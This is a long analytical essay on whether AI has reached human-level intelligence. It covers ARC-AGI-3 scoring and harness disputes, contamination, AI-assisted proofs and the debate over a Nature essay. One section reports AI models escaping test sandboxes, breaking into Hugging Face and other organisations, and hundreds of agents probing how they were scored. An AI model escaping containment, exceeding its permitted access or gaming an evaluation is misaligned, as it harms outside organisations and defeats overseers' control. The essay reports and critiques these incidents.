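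ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on the early-childhood knowledge that Chollet had proposed, including the idea that some things pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Players are told only that this is a game and that they should win it, so they have to work out what counts as winning.

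Winning is not enough for a high score, because the test measures how few moves a system needs compared with people:

level score = (human baseline moves ÷ system's moves)²

A system that takes ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1% for the level, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score. A very efficient system can earn slightly more than 100% on one level, which can offset a slightly inefficient level, but the score for a whole game is capped at 100%.

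Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%. The final result is the average score over all games, not the share of games won. A system that finished every level, but always with 26% more moves than the baseline, would score 63%.

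### Who the people were

The foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486. Participants received about $130 for attending and $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. Nobody mentioned AI to them. The foundation discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games without trying.

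Much of this comparison is sound because the players were new to the games, had a reason to try, and knew as little as the machines did. The incentive doesn't quite match the score, though. People earned money for finishing a game regardless of how many moves they took, so they could press keys freely to see what happened. A bonus for using fewer moves might have led to a tougher baseline. The models aren't told how the foundation will score them either, which makes the conditions more equal but doesn't show how efficient people can be.

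The sample is the weaker part. Hundreds of people took part, but only about ten tried any one game, and all of them could get to a test centre in one American city. Fourteen people tried bp35, one of the 25 games the foundation has made public, and two finished it. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all such people who could finish it runs from 2% to 43%. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values when an even number did. Only two people completed bp35's last level, which has the most weight, so the one who took more moves sets the baseline.

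The human baseline excludes people who got stuck. When the foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. The results it published for the public games add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) finished the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. A system at 70% is thus below the human baseline but probably well above a typical person, and headlines rarely specify which comparison they mean.

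ARC Prize also changed the baseline after launch, from the second-best player on each level to the median player, because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. It put the overall effect at half a percentage point, but the difference could be much larger for a machine close to human level. If the second-best player needs 20 moves and the median player 30, a system that needs 30 scores 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The median is better for comparing AI with ordinary people, but matching it is a smaller achievement than matching a gifted player.

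The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 has a similar problem. More than 400 people took part in the human study, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten of them attempted each task. The human average is often given as 60%, and AI systems that score higher are described as "above the human baseline". However, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that reviewed the documentation, could not establish which group of tasks that average covers.

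### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still below 1% later in the spring. The table shows the scores since then. All the scores come from the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation keeps off the internet but has to send to the companies' servers when it tests their models.

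| Model | Listed by ARC Prize (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's running list, confirms the figures for the first two models and all the adapter scores, though it gives one number per model without naming the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both numbers for GPT-6 Astra. The other standard-harness scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation announced on 4 December. The report appeared in a minor outlet, but its adapter scores match the foundation's list.

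The models also play differently now. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and it solved five games that no earlier model had. GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track its position. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. This figure must describe the runs with the adapter, since a system that efficient could not score as low as 62.7%.

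An AI system can use few moves and still cost more than a person. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost the foundation around $14 in fees, plus $5 if it succeeded. On ARC-AGI-2, AI systems were already cheaper than people by late 2025, when GPT-5.2 solved about half the puzzles for $1.90 each.

The results of 4 December also covered the foundation's annual competition, which uses separate, fully private test sets. Entrants' programs must run offline on modest hardware, so no company server receives the tasks. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, while the previous year's winner scored 24%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports the same score and confirms that it came from the hidden part of the test. In the ARC-AGI-3 track, the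 team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and no one claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### The dispute over the harness

GPT-6 Astra's score differed by 37 percentage points depending on the harness, the software used to run the model on the test. The argument over which harness gives a fair score began in July, when OpenAI's engineers could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old mathematics problem, was so bad at simple games.

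The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the test with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of dropping it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

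OpenAI concluded that the low score reflected the harness. This is persuasive because ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next, while the harness discarded the model's. The conditions were therefore hardly equal, even if both received identical instructions.

The foundation chose a plain harness because it wanted the same interface for every company and had seen how much clever software could raise scores. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. Much of such a score reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. People tested at the centre have no such help, and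 the foundation argued that a generally intelligent machine shouldn't need it either.

OpenAI's two settings contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, so the argument against software written for the benchmark does not apply to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted this distinction, ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows two kinds of run. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the provider adapter uses the company's own system for managing memory.

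The adapter seems the fairer choice for testing whether an AI system can learn a new game as efficiently as people do. It restores memory, which people also have, without telling the model how to play. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so memory evidently mattered more than extra reasoning. However, outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter passes along, so the foundation can't check what the model is remembering.

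The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. Scores from the two setups should not be compared, but a comparison that spread in September did so, giving 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web, which had also printed it, corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%. Comparing scores from different test sets is misleading in the same way. OpenAI's 38.3% in July came from the public games, while the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 came from the semi-private set, so the higher score does not show that OpenAI's model did better.

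### Contamination and saturation

A test of learning is of little use if the model has already studied the answers. Researchers call the problem contamination, meaning that the training data contains test material or something very close to it. The ARC Prize Foundation found an example when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. It gave the model the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, so it must have seen a lot of ARC material in training.

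This doesn't prove that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzles. The foundation suspects that training prepared it for them less directly, by accident or design. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The hidden puzzles then differ from the training puzzles only in their details. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to prevent this by keeping 110 of its 135 games private and giving them different mechanics from the 25 public ones.

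Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% within six months, fast enough to raise suspicion. The Next Web notes that GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as the model it replaced, in the same harness, but exactly the same on a broad index of abilities kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This pattern could mean that the company trained the model on similar games, or that the model acquired a real ability that the index doesn't cover.

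The competition makes simple leakage a less likely explanation, because offline programs also do well on games that never left the foundation's control. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such program, built on a freely available Chinese model. Its agents try a few moves, write down which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, and save useful scripts for later use. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which entrants see before the final scoring. It was not trained on the test games. But Frieder built it for ARC, so its score doesn't show how much the big companies' models benefit from practice on similar material. The human testers also had relevant practice, since some had presumably played video games since childhood.

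The foundation monitors the difference between public and semi-private scores as a safeguard, since a change in that gap could mean the hidden games have leaked. But its documents are inconsistent about which games are harder. According to its paper, the public games are easier, while according to ARC Prize's policy they are harder and semi-private scores should be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones are consistent with the paper. Until the foundation resolves the inconsistency, the gap is a poor way to detect a leak.

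A test is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so it can no longer tell them apart or show how far beyond the human baseline they are. Ten models in ARC Prize's list have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Five have more than 97% on ARC-AGI-3, and small differences among them mean little because the foundation's policy is to run each test once, without averaging. For example, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse at its maximum reasoning setting than at the one two steps below. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, compared with about six months for ARC-AGI-3.

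Humanity's Last Exam was meant to delay saturation by being very difficult. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in early 2025, with about 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. They tested candidate questions on the leading models and kept the ones that the models got wrong, so the very low first scores were partly a result of the selection. Answer keys for questions this hard also contain mistakes. The research laboratory FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined. A model that scored nearly 100% on such questions would be reproducing the errors, which would suggest that its training data had included the answers.

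A more basic limitation of the exam is that no single person could do well in a hundred specialist subjects, so a model outscores every individual long before it outscores the specialists who wrote the questions in their own fields. The score measures how much expert knowledge the model can use in an exam. To compare AI with people, a human group would have to take the same exam with the same time and access to books.

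### Passing as a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran this test in 2025 with students and paid online participants. Each judge exchanged messages with both for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt the character of an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without the character.

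Random guessing would produce 50%, so the machine in character was more convincing than the real people. It was better at giving strangers the impression they expected, and much of that skill came from a prompt that two researchers had written. Longer conversations or expert judges would make the test harder, but the result met Turing's own condition because judges could not reliably identify the machine.

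Hardly anyone noticed. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* uses the episode to support the common charge that people change the standard for intelligence whenever AI meets it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has described how, once a machine can do something, people decide that it never required real intelligence. People came to see chess this way after 1997. According to this argument, someone from 1995 would call a current chatbot intelligent without hesitation.

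Part of the charge is fair, and it can be made against ARC Prize. When the foundation published its human results in the spring, it said that AGI had not arrived and that "This dataset is the receipt." In September, when the machines were above the human baseline, it said it was not claiming the result was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence was lacking. But failing a test is evidence against a machine only if passing it is at least some evidence in the machine's favour.

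A person who plays excellent chess can usually also learn a card game, follow a story and plan a holiday, so chess once seemed a reasonable sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue's victory was real, but it showed that a machine can excel at chess without those other abilities. Giving up a test for that reason is learning from experience. Chollet can also point out that his definition of intelligence has stayed the same since 2019, while the puzzles changed because earlier ones no longer measured it.

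That defence will be harder to make for the next version. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test invention, meaning tasks that call for new ideas. The earlier tests carried weight because ordinary people found them easy. If ARC-AGI-4 requires original ideas that most people never have, a machine could fail it and still be at the level of most people. It would be sensible for the foundation to announce, before anyone takes the test, what it would conclude from a pass.

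### Where people may still be ahead

ARC-AGI-3 no longer looks like the one clear failure that would disprove the claim that AI beats people on all measures, as it did until September 2026. The best system scores 81.2% in the standard harness, still below the human baseline, but that harness restricts the system's memory and not the person's. The score is also far above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, although OpenAI based that estimate on the public games.

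Physical tasks are a more promising place to look for a human advantage, because the games require no bodily skill. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange, though, because people have had a lifetime of practice with their own bodies. Human operators would have to take the same test, steering a robot through the same controls as the model, and their robots might fall over often too.

Learning over long periods may be the deepest difference between AI systems and people, and ARC-AGI-3 barely tests it, since the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The adapter's success shows that notes and summaries can substitute for learning within a game. They may not be enough for what a new employee learns over a year, as thousands of small corrections turn into habits. The closest available measurement is GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage, and that model is more than a year old.

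Knowing one's own limits may be another area where people outperform AI. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate (giving false answers as though they were true) of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, The Next Web reports. Many people would probably admit ignorance more often than that, especially if they were penalized for wrong answers, but this is an assumption without a human sample to support it, and people are overconfident too.

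Burnell and colleagues found that good tests of learning, self-knowledge and social cognition are scarce. The Turing test is not a good test of social cognition, because making a good impression for five minutes is a different skill from noticing that a colleague is upset or that a negotiator is bluffing. Games and examinations are easy to set up, and a computer can score them in seconds. But a test of a year's learning takes a year and needs people willing to stay for all of it.

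## Landmark results and the argument that they show general intelligence

Using an old unsolved problem to test AI avoids two weaknesses of benchmarks. The answer can't have been in the model's training data, because nobody had found it, and the model is compared with everyone who ever tried the problem. But each solution is a single case, and the public hears about the successes while companies keep the failed attempts private. A landmark result therefore shows how good AI is at its best, and it takes a further argument to conclude that AI has general intelligence. Four academics made that argument in *Nature* in February 2026, before any of the four proofs below existed.

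### Four proofs from the autumn of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a formula, the logarithmic integral, that estimates how many primes lie below a number x. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the formula overshoots by about 38,000. Bernhard Riemann traced errors of this kind to the zeta function:

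ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is defined only for some values of s, but the function can be extended to nearly all complex numbers in just one well-behaved way. Riemann conjectured that wherever the extended function equals zero, except at the negative even numbers, the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the formula's error stays below √x × ln x ÷ (8π) once x is past a few thousand. When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million.

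*Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) reports that computers had found more than 12 trillion zeros on the predicted line. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a pattern in number theory can hold in every case checked and still fail. For example, the logarithmic integral overestimates the count of primes at every large x anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes underestimates the count.

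On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. He released about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, rather than an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

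A proof checker can still mislead people if the theorem it accepts isn't the one they had in mind, or if the checker has a bug. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, addressed both worries within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. So the theorem is true, but hardly anybody knows why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem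 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

The local smoothing conjecture is about how waves focus, as sunlight does under a magnifying glass. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that the most extreme focusing is always brief, so a wave is much more spread out at a typical moment than when it is most focused. This would imply the Kakeya conjecture, which is about shapes that contain a needle of length one pointing in every direction. Abram Besicovitch discovered about a century ago that such a shape can have zero area in the plane, but according to the conjecture it always has the full dimension of the space around it. The two conjectures are related because a wave splits into pieces that travel along thin tubes. If the tubes overlapped too heavily, the pieces would pile up for too long.

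Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October 2026 and put the proof into Lean the next day. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation.

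Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. Later refinements lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. It can't go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). OpenAI's models proved that it is 9/4.

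That result has two halves, a faster method and a proof that no method can do better. OpenAI posted the method in October. Soon afterwards, Rafael Pass found an independent proof, three other mathematicians extended the method to every kind of number system the theory covers, and Shpilka (2026) explained it for colleagues in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The second half followed on 24 November, in a 111-page paper with a Lean version that leaves out division. Maier explains that this omission makes little difference to the exponent. For Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), outsiders rebuilt the code from scratch, and two separate checkers accepted it.

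Linear programming is the mathematics of getting the most out of limited resources. An airline might maximise profit subject to limits on planes, crews and fuel, each of which it can write as a linear inequality. The permitted plans form a many-sided shape with one dimension for each decision, and a best plan is at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves along the edges from corner to corner. It is usually fast, but mathematicians have built cases in which it takes exponentially long. Methods known since 1979 guarantee a reasonable running time, but the guarantee depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. On 24 November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of decisions and constraints.

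The same batch of papers disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners of such a shape. On some shapes, therefore, no version of Dantzig's walk can guarantee a short route, so the new algorithm must do more than choose a better route. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in optimization and writes that the release "marks the end of an era". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that a computer has checked the proofs, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time they took or how much people guided the model.

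### Search, recombination and new ideas

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the skeptics Gary Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro cited Terence Tao in attributing AI's successes on the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems by early 2026 to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. They added that some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure. That was a fair point then, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

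The recombination part is harder to assess. One example is the puzzle of colouring every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the smallest possible number of colours was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with an arrangement of 1,581 points. OpenAI's models later ruled out five by proving that if any five-colouring exists, so does a more orderly kind, which they called weakly measurable, and that no weakly measurable five-colouring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the models searched for a bigger arrangement. Measurable colourings were an old idea, but using them to rule out all five-colourings was new.

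One can call this recombination too, but then most human mathematics is recombination, and the word no longer separates machines from people. The matrix result is a different problem for the skeptics, because models that mainly echoed the opinions in their training data would have been expected to favour 2. Instead, the models proved that most experts, who had guessed 2, were wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

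In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had also left a test environment and entered the systems of several outside organisations. Musk cited incidents like these, along with the solved mathematical problems, as signs of the singularity, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that whatever event set off the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

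Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the incident on "incompetence on both sides". He argued that engineers routinely isolate software and that a properly isolated model would not have escaped. He saw tedious automation in the logs, of the kind that unskilled hackers run, and no evidence of anything related to superintelligence. Marcus similarly argued that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incident if they had been in place.

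Experts told Live Science that the models tried to get out because they were pursuing their assigned goals as efficiently as they could. The evaluation group METR, which investigated the OpenAI case, found that about 700 agents had joined in and that their activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. This behaviour is alarming, and it is some evidence that agents can pursue a goal through many steps in unfamiliar systems. But human intruders do the same every week, often against better defences. The break-in, though dangerous, is therefore evidence that AI is as good as skilled people at some things, not that its abilities are superhuman.

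### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with a yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is competence across many kinds of cognitive task, with real depth in each. It has no exact threshold.
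3. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a body or a humanlike way of working.
4. People credit each other with it on the basis of behaviour, and fairness requires the same standard for machines.
5. Current language models behave in ways that would earn a person the credit, and general intelligence best explains that behaviour.

The argument rests mainly on its fourth premise, which concerns how people judge understanding in one another. The essay, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, holds that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and that no single test is decisive. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, reports that the essay sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads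 and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The essay claims only the lower two tiers for the models of early 2026. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes some of the evidence, including the Turing test result for GPT-4.5, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed.

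The argument from such evidence to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts the hypothesis that best accounts for the facts. The main rival hypothesis is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues object that this hypothesis is revised after every success to predict failure just beyond what AI has already done. Their objection is stronger now than when they made it, because a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis, even with a mathematician guiding it, needs so many abilities beyond recombining patterns that calling it a parrot no longer explains what it does.

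Much of the essay rejects supposed requirements for intelligence. Individual people make mistakes and know little outside their own fields, so neither perfection nor universal mastery can be necessary. The essay compares hallucination to false memories and cognitive biases. It compares a model that acts only when asked to the Oracle of Delphi, which people could consider intelligent even though it only answered questions. It dismisses the objection that models need enormous amounts of data by pointing out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This directly rejects Chollet's view, under which the faster learner would be more intelligent.

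The essay's treatment of embodiment drew the most convincing criticism. The essay points out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noted that the essay starts from the usual definition of AGI, which requires a system to manage nearly every cognitive task people can. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien is intelligent but doesn't meet the definition. Will Conner added that Hawking had a body and goals of his own throughout his life, so he is a poor example of intelligence without them. I would say only that the examples show a thinker can do without moving much, but not without ever having acted in the world.

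The conclusion is narrower than the headlines about it. Chen told Johnson that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and that current models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans" do. A reader could accept all five premises and still deny that AI beats people on every measure, since the third premise allows for gaps. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use interchangeably with superintelligence. The post concludes that human-level intelligence is a mixed collection of abilities, so the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

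### Objections to judging by behaviour

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, uses an old thought experiment to object to judging intelligence by behaviour. A look-up table with a stored reply to every possible message would behave exactly like an intelligent conversational partner, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because 50,000 possible tokens give about 10^470 messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that something could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent. He is right about that, but somebody would have to fill in the table, and they could not have included a proof that nobody had yet found. The landmark results are therefore better evidence against the look-up explanation than any amount of fluent conversation.

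Maudlin also argues that where behaviour came from is relevant evidence, and that using it is not bias. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but not after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing wax fruit. Vannacci (2026) argues similarly in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we don't fully know how minds produce intelligent behaviour, but we do know how language models work, because people built them to predict tokens. On this view, that mechanism already explains what they do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence.

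The argument is too broad because it would also apply to people. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the known workings of nerve cells, the explanation would not need to mention intelligence, but nobody would conclude that people were unintelligent. "It predicts tokens" is also true both of a model that fails at arithmetic and of one that solves open problems, so explaining the difference between them requires another level of explanation. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded, which suggests that the mechanism is less well known than Vannacci assumes.

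Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the inference on empirical grounds. They say that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies train for them, and that models that score well can falter when real conditions differ only slightly. They take general intelligence to have originally meant flexibility in unfamiliar situations, which they say remains elusive. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among pictures they had never seen, without anyone concluding that pigeons reason abstractly. However, the pigeons showed only one skill, so the comparison does not address the argument made by Chen and his co-authors, which relies on breadth.

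A better piece of their evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. If current models still do this, their judgement differs from people's in a way that scores for correct answers would not show. But the experiment and the systems it tested date from 2025. The claim that models struggle with long chains of reasoning is also dated, and is difficult to maintain after a proof of 17 million lines. Their point that people still set the tasks and correct the results has held up better, at least for the Riemann proof.

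The philosopher Edward Feser, who works in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, defines intelligence differently, as the power to grasp abstract concepts, combine them into judgements and reason from one judgement to another. He thinks computers lack this power because their symbols mean something only to the people who use them. One argument he draws on is that nothing in a calculator's wiring settles whether it computes addition or some other function that gives the same answers for every sum the calculator will ever do and different answers elsewhere, but a person who thinks of addition means addition. If this is right, no performance could count as evidence of intelligence, since a machine could match every human answer without having a thought. However, the brain's wiring seems to leave the same thing unsettled. Feser accepts this and concludes that the intellect is not wholly physical,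 so anyone who rejects that conclusion has reason to doubt the argument against machines as well. The *Nature* essay doesn't discuss this tradition, but it says that having a model of the world requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances differed.

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. They consider it a category error to measure a machine against an individual, because even scientists depend on shared language, methods and institutions. They add that AI learns from a narrow slice of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten languages.

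Their picture fits the autumn's results quite well. Alpöge's proof relies on Mathlib, which a community built over years, and a community also verified the proof. But every human mathematician relies on the work of others too, and nobody concludes that individual mathematicians lack intelligence. The collective may not always win, either. The mathematician Gil Kalai helped run the Polymath projects, in which dozens of people worked together online on one problem. In 2010 he devoted one of these projects to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It didn't settle the question, but OpenAI's model did. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, now reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. Their claim that AI systems process information in isolation also looks dated after hundreds of agents acted together at Hugging Face. Their point about standards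 still holds, because an AI that outperforms any one person has not necessarily outperformed humanity.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus drew up his list of ten feats in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute for verifying AI systems, and they bet on how many AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if it can do at least eight. A panel decides the outcome, so the assessments in the table are judgements.

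| Task | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately | Unsettled; models can process video, but humour and motive need human judges |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and character | Probably close, though answers that go beyond the literal text are hard to grade |
| Write lively short biographies and obituaries without inventions | Doubtful without looking facts up, given GPT-6 Astra's 51% hallucination rate |
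| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Close; models match people on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are small and need no reflexes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unsettled; software can check the citations, but not the persuasiveness |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Partly done; agents write far longer programs, but "bug-free" is a strict standard |
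| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguably done in mathematics, if the models worked largely alone |
| Turn written proofs from the literature into a form computers can check | Probably done; models do it for their own long proofs within a day |

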